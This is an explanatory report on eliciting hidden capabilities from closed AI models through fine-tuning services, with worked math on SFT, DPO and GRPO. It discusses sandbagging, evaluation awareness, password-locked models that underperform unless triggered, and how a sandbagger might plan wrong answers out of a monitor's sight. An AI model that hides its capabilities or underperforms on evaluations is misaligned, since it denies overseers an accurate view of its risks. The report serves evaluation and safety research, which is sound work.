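# What closed-model fine-tuning services leave out, and what that costs in eliciting hidden capabilities

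## What is capability elicitation, and why does access to training matter?

Capability elicitation means getting an AI model to perform a task as well as it can. It matters most in tests for dangerous skills. Before a company releases a language model, its staff or an outside evaluator may check whether the model could help someone do things like break into a computer network or make a pathogen. The evaluator gives the model related tasks and counts the successes. A high score is fairly easy to interpret because the model has done the tasks, but a low score could mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the test failed to bring it out. Under-elicitation occurs when an evaluator measures less skill than the model has because the elicitation method was too weak.

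Evaluators can draw out more of a model's capabilities by writing better prompts, giving the model tools, or training it further on the task. How much training they can do depends on their access. Many leading models are closed, meaning that the company keeps the model's parameters, or weights, on its own servers and others can reach the model only through a programming interface (API). Some companies also sell fine-tuning through the API, where a customer supplies training material and the company trains a version of the model on it. In this report, an API customer is anyone confined to the interface, and a weight holder is anyone who has the parameters and can run any training or modification on them.

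METR (2024), a research organisation that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, explains in its example elicitation guidelines why evaluators should do more than test a model as supplied. Other people may later fine-tune or modify the model, for instance if someone steals it. Even if nobody can, many users will try many prompts on a widely used model, and it is hard to predict the most they will be able to get from it. An outside evaluator may also worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test, and active elicitation makes that harder to do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise under-elicitation, with fine-tuning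 among the examples. These methods are still immature, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are in general not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

### Why a capable model may score low

Poor prompting is the most common cause. METR lists examples of what it calls "spurious" failures: the evaluator's software cuts off the end of the instructions, the model wrongly claims that it cannot use the internet, or it submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. These failures have little to do with underlying skill, and a bug fix or a better prompt usually corrects them, but they can change scores a great deal. *Frontier Lag*, a 2026 audit of academic AI evaluations, cites METR's finding that on certain agentic tasks (tasks where the model acts in many steps with tools), differences in elicitation changed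 results much more than differences between model versions. The audit concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about one test set-up if it doesn't describe the elicitation used.

A suppressed skill is one that the model still has but does not show. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some also try "unlearning", which is further training meant to delete hazardous knowledge. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites a growing body of work in which such techniques only hide the ability, and a well-designed prompt can often bring it back. Evaluators can see an explicit refusal, but shallow unlearning can leave a model that simply answers badly, with the same test scores as a model that lacks the knowledge.

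Sandbagging is when a model conceals its capabilities by underperforming on an evaluation. This concern assumes that a model can tell an evaluation from ordinary use, and *Evaluation Awareness* (O'Brien) reports that OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic have all shown frontier models doing so with high reliability. The distinction between sandbagging and suppressed skills is unclear. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, lists shallow unlearning among the ways a developer could cause sandbagging by mistake.

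These causes produce the same low score but call for different remedies. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* considers how concentrated the underperformance is. A general reluctance to do harm probably shows up across many tasks, so a developer can likely remove it by mixing some dangerous tasks into ordinary helpfulness training. A sandbagging model could hold back on only the few tasks that matter strategically. General training would then have little effect, and the evaluator would have to fine-tune on the dangerous task itself.

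Training can elicit capabilities that a prompt cannot because it changes the model itself, making underperformance less likely. Redwood Research breaks this argument into steps, any of which can fail. The model has to underperform on the training tasks too, since otherwise there is nothing to correct. The training signal has to penalise underperformance, which it won't do if the people who write the example answers or judge the attempts are less able than the model. Training then has to succeed in replacing the penalised behaviour with better behaviour.

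### What the two kinds of user can reach

Suppose someone asks a model how many legs a spider has, and it answers "six". Software first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. This arithmetic uses weights (the parameters mentioned above), often billions of them, which are set during training and don't change between questions. The numbers it computes along the way for a particular question are called activations. The final output is a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Suppose "six" gets 4, "eight" gets 3 and "ten" gets 1, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. Raising the constant e to each logit and dividing by the total converts them to probabilities, about 71% for "six" and 26% for "eight". The logits show that the right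 answer was a close second, which a reader can't tell from the answer alone.

Suppose we now train the model on the correct answer, "eight". The training program computes a loss, a number that grows as the model makes "eight" less likely. It then computes the gradient, which lists how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. The program shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and after repeated steps "eight" becomes more likely than "six".

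An API customer and a weight holder have very different shares of this machinery.

| Action | API customer | Weight holder |
|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read answers | Yes | Yes |
| Train on example answers | Yes, where the provider offers it | Yes |
| Train on pairs of answers marked better and worse | On some services | Yes |
| Reinforce answers that score well with one's own grader (a rule, program or model that gives each answer a number) | On some services; the provider runs the process | Yes, with control of the whole process |
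| See the probabilities of possible next tokens | In part at most | Yes, for the whole vocabulary |
| Write a new loss function | No | Yes |
| Read the gradients | No | Yes |
| Read or change the activations | No | Yes |
| Edit the weights directly | No | Yes |
| Copy the model | No | Yes |

Researchers on AI auditing usually describe access as black-box (queries and answers only), grey-box (some view of the internals) or white-box (the full system). Fine-tuning services don't fit neatly into these categories. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) treats fine-tuning as a white-box technique. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) classes training on one's own data as grey-box and training with one's own loss function as white-box. The second classification seems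 better, because supplying data to somebody else's training program gives much less control than writing the program. However, its grey-box entry is for "unfiltered" fine-tuning, which an ordinary customer may not get.

### Testing the test: password-locked models

It is hard to measure how much the missing methods would add, because nobody knows a real model's true level of skill. A score that stays low after fine-tuning may mean that the skill is absent or that the fine-tuning was too weak, and a score that rises may mean that the training taught the model something new. Greenblatt and colleagues offer a rough way to tell whether a model already has a capability. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses on a representative set of inputs, and it possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate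 French words as a professional translator would, but it could not include a French–English dictionary, because the prompt would then supply the skill. A capability is hidden from an evaluator when a reasonable prompt would elicit it but the evaluator does not know that prompt.

Their solution was to build models with a hidden skill of known size, which they call password-locked models. The recipe needs a strong model and a weak one. For coding tasks the strong model came from a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters and the weak one from Pythia-1B, with about 1 billion. The researchers first trained the weak model to imitate the strong one, so that it would at least make a serious attempt at each problem. They then collected answers from both and assembled a training set from two kinds of example:

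- problem → weak model's answer
- password + problem + password → strong model's answer

Finally, they fine-tuned the DeepSeek model on the mixture. The resulting model writes good code when the password surrounds the problem and otherwise imitates the much weaker model. To test an elicitation method, the experimenter applies it without using the password and measures how much the score rises. The experimenter then compares that score with the model's score when given the password, which shows what the model could already do.

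Taylor and colleagues used the same design with larger models. One model, Cedar, started as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and was trained to imitate one with 8 billion. One question asked it to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones and four chairs. With the password, Cedar gave the correct total, 11. Without it, Cedar answered 8, after reasoning that looked like the small model's genuine mistakes. The password could also be a formatting change. Another model, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and it showed its full skill when the tool descriptions were indented by two spaces instead of the usual four. The rules of the exercise required the password to raise the score by at least 10 percentage points on some task and to give no hint about how to solve it.

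These models are stand-ins for real sandbagging, and they probably make elicitation look easier than it would be. Researchers trained them to follow a simple rule, whereas a model that sandbagged for reasons of its own might decide case by case and adapt to attempts to elicit its abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues add that they trained the strong behaviour into the model specifically, so it may be easier to elicit than a naturally hidden skill. The locked model also makes real but clumsy attempts, and some succeed, which gives reinforcement learning (training that strengthens whichever attempts score well) something to strengthen. A determined sandbagger might never make a good attempt. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, therefore trained models to underperform through deliberate strategies instead of imitating a weaker model. This is closer to real sandbagging,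 though the researchers still trained the behaviour in.

Password-locked models may be harder to catch than real sandbaggers in one respect. Taylor and colleagues note that a real sandbagger might have to reason its way to underperforming, perhaps in text that a monitor could read, while a locked model underperforms without that reasoning. This difference matters more for catching a sandbagger than for recovering its skill. If an elicitation method fails on a password-locked model, there is little reason to expect it to work on a real sandbagger. Success on a locked model is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than failure.

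### Measuring how much a method recovers

Greenblatt and colleagues report plain scores next to the score with the password. To compare experiments with different tasks and models, it helps to convert these into a recovery fraction, the share of the gap between locked and unlocked performance that a method closes:

recovery fraction = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

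Suppose a model solves 20% of problems when locked and 60% with the password, and that fine-tuning without the password brings it to 50%. The method has recovered 30 of the 40 hidden percentage points, so the fraction is 0.75. A value of 0 means the method recovered none of them. A value above 1 suggests that the training taught the model something beyond what the password unlocks.

The recovery fraction is less reliable when the gap is small. On a test of 100 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. This produces an error in the fraction of about 0.125 when the gap is 40 points, and 0.5 when it is 10 points, the minimum that Taylor and colleagues allowed. With an error of 0.5, a single run provides very little information. The fraction also depends on how well the researchers made the lock, so a low value can result just as easily from a lock that is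 hard to remove as from a weak elicitation method.

An evaluator of a real closed model has no password, so she cannot compute the fraction. She can instead look at models whose true capability was known and compare how the methods available to her performed with how the unavailable ones did. The questions are then which methods an API customer lacks and how much they add.

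## What do closed-model fine-tuning services offer and withhold?

Providers sell up to three ways of training a closed model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the customer uploads demonstrations, examples of a task done well, and the model learns to reproduce them. In preference tuning, the customer uploads pairs of answers to the same prompt and marks the better answer in each pair. Training then makes the better answer more likely relative to the other, usually through direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT), the customer uploads prompts and a grader. The provider samples several answers to each prompt, scores them with the grader and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

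Providers built their fine-tuning services for businesses. Microsoft suggests using them to teach a model medical or legal terminology, a brand's voice or a strict output format. An evaluator looking for a hidden skill needs things that a company with a customer-service chatbot would not need.

### Which models can customers tune?

The table shows what the services offer as of December 2026. The rows for Azure (Microsoft's cloud) and Bedrock (Amazon's service for renting AI models) are based on documentation from February to July 2026, and these offerings change every few months.

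| Provider | Tunable models | Methods | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | SFT, preference tuning | Active existing customers only; no new jobs from 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft Azure | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano | SFT; preference tuning on all but GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers |
| Microsoft Azure | o4-mini, GPT-5 | RFT | GPT-5 by invitation only |
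| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite, 2.5 Pro and the 2.5 Flash series | SFT; preference tuning on 3.5 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash-Lite | Google Cloud customers |
| Amazon Bedrock | Nova 2 Lite, Nova Lite, Nova Micro, Nova Pro | SFT; RFT on Nova 2 Lite | AWS customers |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | SFT | Through Amazon Bedrock |
| Mistral | Mistral Large (2411), Mistral Nemo, Ministral 3B | SFT | Through Microsoft Azure |

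GPT-5 is the strongest OpenAI model in the table, but few people can fine-tune it. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes the service for GPT-5 as generally available but open by invitation only, a status that Microsoft called "gated GA" in a post of 30 May 2026. An outside evaluator therefore still needs Microsoft's permission to use it. The other models that customers can fine-tune on Azure are ageing. *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party tracker, lists 14 October 2026 as Azure's retirement date for the ordinary versions of the GPT-4.1 models. Microsoft retires fine-tuned models on a separate schedule, so customers may be able to use tuned versions for longer. Microsoft announced in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) that current customers could continue training those two models.

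Google's offer is more recent. The list of Google models that support supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes from a news summary, StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026). Its headline suggests a 3.5 Pro model, but the text names only 2.5 Pro. Google's *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI* covers the two older Flash models, and the sample code in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* trains Gemini 3.5 Flash.

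AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. Azure and Bedrock also tune open-weight models such as Meta's Llama series, but an evaluator gains little from that, since she could download and train those models herself. AWS and Microsoft also sell deeper customisation, but only for their own models, through AWS's Nova Forge (described by VentureBeat) and Microsoft's Frontier Tuning (covered in Constellation Research's *Why Microsoft AI's approach is right time, right place*).

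Closed-model fine-tuning services mostly exclude their providers' newest and largest models, and fine-tuning can't elicit capabilities from a model that the service won't train. OpenAI's public documentation listed no GPT-5 model as tunable in April 2026, according to *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (OpenAI Developer Community, 2026). The company now steers customers of its retiring models to the GPT-6 generation. Fine-tuning results from public services therefore mostly describe models at least one generation old.

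Services also rarely offer both methods for the same model. Microsoft lists the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families for training on demonstrations only, and o4-mini and GPT-5 for training with a grader only. An evaluator therefore could not train an OpenAI model on demonstrations of a task and then reinforce that same model's best attempts. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite is listed for both methods, but it is a small model.

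### OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing its service in stages, which OpenAI sets out on its page of planned shutdowns:

- **7 May 2026:** organisations that had never run fine-tuning could no longer start.
- **2 July 2026:** organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost the ability to create jobs.
- **6 January 2027:** the remaining customers lose it too.

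OpenAI will keep existing tuned models running until it retires their base models. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will all shut down on 14 January 2027, along with their tuned versions, so a customer who finishes a training job on 5 January will have nine days to use the result.

OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) service has almost certainly lost its only model. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists o4-mini as the only model that supports RFT. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, in April 2026 the company scheduled o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions for shutdown on 23 October. By November it had removed o4-mini from its list of upcoming shutdowns, as one would expect if the shutdown went ahead on time. Customers who want RFT on an OpenAI model now have to look to Azure.

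A tuned model that exists only on a provider's servers is lost when the service ends, so after 14 January nobody will be able to rerun a published experiment on a fine-tuned GPT-4o or try a better elicitation method on the same model.

### Settings and adapters

OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, a reference page for programmers, lists everything a customer may change. SFT has three main settings. The customer may choose from 1 to 50 epochs, which are passes through the training data. The batch size, from 1 to 256, is the number of examples processed before each change to the weights. The learning rate determines how far each change moves the weights, and the customer supplies only a multiplier on a rate that OpenAI chooses. Preference tuning adds beta, a number up to 2 that controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting behaviour. RFT adds a multiplier of up to 10 on the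 computation spent exploring possible answers, a choice of low, medium or high reasoning effort, and settings for how often and how thoroughly to test progress.

Amazon allows less training than OpenAI. *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning* (AWS News, 2026) lists the main settings for Nova as the number of epochs (1 to 5), a learning-rate multiplier and the number of warm-up steps, during which the learning rate climbs to its full value. An evaluator with 100 demonstrations could update the weights at most 500 times in five epochs, compared with 5,000 times in the 50 epochs OpenAI allows. Microsoft acknowledges that its standard service has fewer settings than its alternative, in which customers rent the machines and run training themselves. But the alternative does not include OpenAI's models.

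These limits are probably less of a handicap than they seem. An evaluator who does not know the underlying learning rate can still train several versions with different multipliers, such as 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, and keep the one that does best on questions held back from training. But if she tries only the default, the rate may be so low that training barely changes the model, or so high that it damages the model's other abilities. Either problem can produce a low score that looks like a missing skill.

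The fixed loss is harder to make up for. In standard SFT, the loss for an answer is the sum, over its tokens, of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. When the model gave "eight" a probability of 26%, that token added about 1.35 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 90%, the token adds only about 0.11. Every token counts equally, so in a 200-token answer where only five tokens contain the result, those five supply 2.5% of the terms, and the rest teach the model phrasing. A weight holder could count each of the five tokens ten times, which would raise their share to about 20%. She could also add a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks, so that hard training on one skill does less damage to others. The API customer can't change the formula, but she can write shorter answers so that the tokens containing the result make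 up a larger share.

She may also have little control over which weights the training changes. Many fine-tuning systems leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model's calculations. The common design, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. A 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-16 adapter for it multiplies a 4,096 × 16 matrix by a 16 × 4,096 matrix, so it has 131,072 adjustable numbers, about 0.8% as many. A rank-1 adapter has 8,192, or about 0.05%.

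Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* lists adapter sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for preference tuning, which presumably refer to rank. Customers can't choose which layers receive the adapter. OpenAI has no adapter setting, so customers can't tell from the settings whether a job trains an adapter or the whole model.

How much a small adapter hinders elicitation is hard to measure. Teaching a model a new skill plausibly takes more adjustable weights than getting it to use one it already has, so a small adapter may hinder elicitation less than ordinary training. But an evaluator whose attempt fails would want to know whether the adapter was too small. Someone with access to the weights can find out by training a larger adapter or the whole model. A Gemini customer can't go above an adapter size of 16, and an OpenAI customer can't run the comparison.

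### Training data and hidden reasoning

Every service requires training data in a fixed format. The customer uploads a text file with one example per line, and for chat models each example is a conversation with labelled speakers. For RFT, Microsoft also requires the last message in each example to come from the user, so the model always has to write its reply from the beginning. Someone with the model's weights could start training from any point in a reply, such as halfway through a correct solution, so that a model that never gets past the opening steps can practise the later ones.

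The caps on data are generous by comparison. OpenAI accepts up to 50,000 training examples for RFT, and AWS's *Fine-tune Amazon Nova models with reinforcement fine-tuning* sets a maximum of 20,000 prompts. Google's preference tuning allows ten million examples, but limits the file to 1 GB and each example to 131,072 tokens. Few evaluators will reach these numbers. OpenAI recommends starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples, and an evaluator who has to pay experts to demonstrate a rare skill may struggle to collect even that many.

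Google's 1 GB file limit might constrain training on long tasks. At roughly four bytes of English text per token, an example of the maximum length takes up about half a megabyte, so a file holds around 1,900 of them, which is still enough for most purposes. Google accepts only text for preference tuning, which rules out tasks that depend on images. Microsoft pauses reinforcement fine-tuning jobs when they reach $5,000 in training costs, but the customer can resume them.

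A more serious limit is that OpenAI and Microsoft don't show customers the model's reasoning, and report only how many tokens it used. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and this text, often called a reasoning trace, can be far longer than the answer. In a sample training log that OpenAI published, o4-mini produced an average of 3,376 tokens per attempt, of which 3,330 were reasoning. The reinforcement service does train this hidden reasoning, because it strengthens the working behind high-scoring answers along with the answers themselves.

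The customer cannot supply reasoning either. An RFT example contains a prompt and any reference material the grader needs, but has no place for a worked solution for the model to imitate. Because o4-mini and GPT-5 accept only RFT, an evaluator who knows how an expert would solve a problem cannot show them directly and can only reward them for finding a good approach themselves. Google offers SFT on Gemini models that reason before answering, but Google Cloud describes a supervised example as a prompt and a target response. An evaluator can therefore demonstrate the response but not the reasoning that should lead to it.

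Hidden reasoning also makes it harder to tell why a score stays low. Taylor and colleagues thought a sandbagging model might have to plan its wrong answers in its reasoning. If it does, someone with the weights can find the plan by reading the traces during training, but a customer sees only the token count. That count is hard to interpret because, as OpenAI and Microsoft both explain, a model may learn to use fewer reasoning tokens for the same reward or more for a higher one. A fall from 3,000 tokens to 1,000 could mean that the model has become more efficient or that it has stopped working through the problems.

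High scores are also harder to interpret when customers can't read the model's reasoning traces. OpenAI warns customers that training that rewards lucky guesses can reinforce correct answers reached through wrong reasoning. Someone reading the traces would often notice this, but without them customers have to prevent it beforehand by choosing tasks whose answers are hard to guess.

### What the customer gets back

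Customers never receive the trained model. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference lists operations for creating, pausing, resuming, cancelling and inspecting jobs, listing and sharing saved versions, and testing graders, but none for downloading the weights. Customers prompt the tuned model through the same interface as before. AWS likewise runs tuned Nova models inside Bedrock, and Microsoft lets customers copy a saved model between regions and subscriptions, but only within their own organisation's account.

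Customers can use a model only through the provider's interface, even if they fine-tuned it themselves. If fine-tuning recovers part of a hidden skill, they can only train the model again or write better prompts, whereas someone with the weights could also change its activations or edit the weights.

Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training, partly make up for this. OpenAI saves one each time it tests an RFT job on the validation set, a group of prompts held back from training, and keeps the three with the highest average reward. This usually suits an evaluator who wants the highest score. But if the model has learned to exploit a flaw in the grader, the highest-scoring checkpoints may be the ones that exploit it most, and OpenAI may already have discarded an earlier one that didn't. A customer who suspects this in time can pause the job to save an extra checkpoint,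 but she can't go back later to find out when the behaviour changed.

Google Cloud lets customers choose a checkpoint and continue training from it (*Use continuous tuning for Gemini models*), and recommends starting with SFT on the preferred answers before switching to preference tuning. This is useful for elicitation because an evaluator can use demonstrations to get a model to seriously attempt a task, then use comparisons to improve its attempts.

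Token probabilities are the other missing output. An API returns probabilities for a few likely tokens at best, and the sample log for OpenAI's reinforcement service has average rewards, token counts, errors and timings but no token probabilities. This matters most when a model has a skill that it rarely shows. Suppose an evaluator has a correct solution to a coding problem that is 200 tokens long, and the model gives each token in it a probability of 95% given the ones before. The probability of the whole solution is

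0.95^200 ≈ 0.000035,

or about 1 in 28,500. A weight holder can calculate this by running the solution through the model once. Now suppose that training raises the figure for each token to 97%. The solution has become about 65 times more likely, at roughly 1 in 440, and the weight holder sees that the training is working. An API customer who draws 100 answers before training and 100 after it would probably not see that solution in either batch. The model might find other correct solutions, so sampling still tells her something. But she could easily conclude that the training had no effect and stop too early.

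Sampling also cannot distinguish an absent skill from a very rare one. OpenAI tells customers that RFT will not help if the model never succeeds at a task. But when a customer sees no successes in 100 attempts, the true success rate could still be 1 in 200, which RFT might be able to build on with enough attempts per prompt.

### Screening and safety checks

OpenAI checks fine-tuning jobs before and after training. When a customer starts an RFT job, an automated system screens the training file "for product safety reasons" and also screens the test file. After training, OpenAI assesses the new model's behaviour in 13 categories, including advice that violates OpenAI's policies, instructions for illegal acts, violence, threats, self-harm, sexual content and sensitive data. If the model misses the pass threshold in any category, OpenAI blocks its deployment and tells the customer which categories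 it failed. OpenAI also screens copies of the model that a customer saves by pausing a job for safety.

For most customers this is a minor delay, but it may prevent an evaluator of dangerous skills from doing her work. She may have to train the model on the dangerous task itself, for the reasons Redwood Research gave. To find out whether a model can break into computer networks, she would want to train it on demonstrations of successful break-ins, which are an obvious target for a safety screen. If the screen rejects her file, she can only use harmless tasks that seem to need similar abilities, such as ordinary programming, and training on these could fail to remove a narrow refusal to hack.

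The safety check after training creates a different problem. An evaluator wants the model to show its dangerous skill freely, but a model that does so is more likely to fail the check. Suppose she trains ten versions with different data and settings, and the four that show the most skill fail. She can test only the other six, so their best score understates what her training achieved, and she can't tell by how much.

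An evaluator also can't treat a blocked model as proof that it has the skill. The 13 categories concern the kind of content a model produces, and a model can write confident but useless instructions for an illegal act. A block suggests that training has made the model more willing to produce forbidden material, but it is little evidence of its competence. When the evaluator reports her results, she should list blocked runs as missing data rather than as failed elicitations.

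It is hard to predict how often this would happen. None of the 13 categories is specifically about cyberattacks or biological weapons, although the one for illegal acts could cover both. An exercise in which a model breaks into a practice server might pass because it resembles ordinary security training. Greenblatt et al. and Taylor et al. tested elicitation mostly on models whose weights they held, so their results do not include any loss from screening. An evaluator who uses a public service has to allow separately for that loss, which will tend to be largest for the skills that worry people most.

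### Why the providers set these limits

Providers give some of their reasons. OpenAI says it screens files for product safety. It also said it was retiring older models, including o4-mini, to improve reliability and make choosing a model easier, according to a notice reproduced in OpenAI Developer Community's *Deprecation notice*. It has said less about why it is ending fine-tuning. A customer quoted the email about this in OpenAI Developer Community's *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, and the quoted text contains no reason. The customer guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

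Providers leave out many settings to keep their services simple. OpenAI presents RFT as a way to use reinforcement learning without managing the infrastructure. Microsoft similarly says that its standard service spares customers from renting their own machines and lets the company train many customers' models efficiently on shared ones. Someone who wants a model to fill in forms correctly is probably better off with a few settings than with dozens. A fixed training program is also easier to keep reliable than one that runs whatever code a customer sends.

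Companies have a stronger case for withholding the weights. The weights are the product they sell, and a company cannot take them back after handing them over. Anyone who receives them can train away the model's refusals unchecked. Reasoning traces and full token probabilities reveal less, but a competitor can use both to train a cheaper imitation. These risks remain even when the customer is a well-meaning evaluator, because her copy can be stolen.

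Screening is easier to relax, because a provider could switch it off for a trusted evaluator without sharing the model's weights. This would be the "unfiltered" fine-tuning that Charnock and colleagues list as a form of grey-box access. On the ordinary service, the provider has little besides the training file to judge by. Demonstrations that would help an evaluator bring out a dangerous skill would also help an attacker, and OpenAI has good reason to block them from either.

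## How much can a model learn from each kind of training signal?

Demonstrations, preference pairs and grader scores give a model different amounts of information about the answer it should produce. Someone with the model's weights can also train it on another model's full token probabilities. In the formulas below, x is a prompt, y is an answer, and p(y | x) is the probability that the model answers x with y.

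### Demonstrations

Added up over an answer's tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the SFT loss from the previous section equals minus the logarithm of the whole answer's probability:

loss = −ln p(y | x) = −[ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

Each term is conditioned on the prompt and all the earlier correct tokens, even if the model would have written different ones.

Training lowers this loss by raising the correct token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that token's current probability, and lowering every other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability. In the spider example, where the model gave "six" 71%, "eight" 26% and "ten" 4%, training on the demonstration "eight" pushes the logit for "eight" up by 0.74 units and the logit for "six" down by 0.71. If "eight" had started at one in a million, the upward push would have been 0.999999. SFT therefore pushes hardest towards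 the tokens the model is least likely to write, including those it would never have written unprompted.

A strong training signal doesn't guarantee a good result. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* points out that a model trained on demonstrations practises only on text that someone else wrote. When it makes an early mistake that the demonstrator never made, it has to continue from unfamiliar text and may make more mistakes, especially in long tasks. It may also copy an expert's style and confidence without the accuracy.

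### Preference pairs

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train on ranked answers without reinforcement learning. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, starts from an imaginary reward r(x, y) for each answer. Suppose we want a model that earns a high reward but stays close to a reference model, usually the model before preference tuning, whose probabilities are p₀. The best such model is

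p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here β sets how strongly we hold the model to the reference, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r = β ln(p/p₀) + β ln Z. We then assume that people prefer answer y₊ to answer y₋ with probability σ(r₊ − r₋), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns any number into a probability. Both answers have the same prompt, so Z cancels, and the loss is

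loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p(y₊ | x)/p₀(y₊ | x)) − ln(p(y₋ | x)/p₀(y₋ | x))])

At the start of training, p equals p₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to about 0.63.

But the formula depends only on the difference between the two changes. Suppose instead that the better answer becomes half as likely and the worse one a hundred times less likely. The loss falls further, to 0.52, although the model is now less likely to give the answer we wanted. This is a problem for elicitation, because the loss can fall even as the model becomes less likely to succeed. Google recommends starting with SFT on the better answers, which at least raises their starting probability.

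How much a model can learn from preference tuning depends on who wrote the answers being compared. If an expert wrote the better answer in a pair, training on that pair can push the model towards text it would otherwise never produce, as a demonstration does. If the evaluator sampled both answers from the model, the model must first produce a good one.

### Scores on the model's own attempts

In reinforcement learning, the model writes an attempt y and a grader gives it a reward R. The aim is to raise the average reward, which we can call J. The standard formula for doing this, the policy gradient, is

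gradient of J = average over attempts of [R × gradient of ln p(y | x)]

The second factor is the update that SFT would make if the attempt were a demonstration, so the method resembles SFT on the model's own attempts, with each attempt weighted by its reward.

Raw rewards make poor weights, because on an easy prompt even a mediocre attempt may score well. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, instead compares each attempt with others at the same prompt. The model makes G attempts, and attempt number i gets the advantage

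A_i = (R_i − mean of the G rewards) / (standard deviation of the G rewards)

GRPO replaces the reward R in the policy gradient with an advantage, which is the attempt's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely. This gives a success more weight when successes are rare. If one attempt in 16 passes and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the success gets an advantage of 3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. If eight of the 16 pass, each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1.

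The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains another model to predict how well an attempt should score. GRPO doesn't need that model, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that people usually run it with many more attempts per prompt because its training signal comes entirely from comparing attempts at the same prompt. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a benchmark of competition mathematics from 46.8% to 51.7%.

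Some versions don't divide by the standard deviation. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) uses one of these and notes that every step of an attempt gets the same weight. If a model makes a mistake halfway through a solution and then corrects it, a passing grade reinforces both the mistake and the correction.

### When every attempt gets the same score

If all 16 attempts at a prompt fail, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that this makes the GRPO formula undefined, and that standard implementations set all the advantages to zero. The model then learns nothing from the rewards on that prompt. The same happens if every attempt passes. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls these zero-variance prompts.

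How often this happens depends on s, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. The chance that a group of G attempts contains at least one success is

1 − (1 − s)^G

If a model succeeds on 0.1% of attempts (s = 0.001) and makes 16 attempts per prompt (G = 16), the chance that a prompt gives it any signal is 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6%. With s = 0.1, the chance is about 81%. A model that succeeds a hundred times as often therefore gets a signal from about fifty times as many prompts.

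SFT has no such threshold. Suppose a prompt has only one correct answer. Averaged over many attempts, the policy gradient is the SFT gradient multiplied by the answer's probability. At a probability of 0.001, it is a thousand times weaker on average, and in practice the model goes through many attempts with no update before a rare success produces a large one. GRPO gives extra weight to rare successes, which makes that update larger but has no effect on a group without a success.

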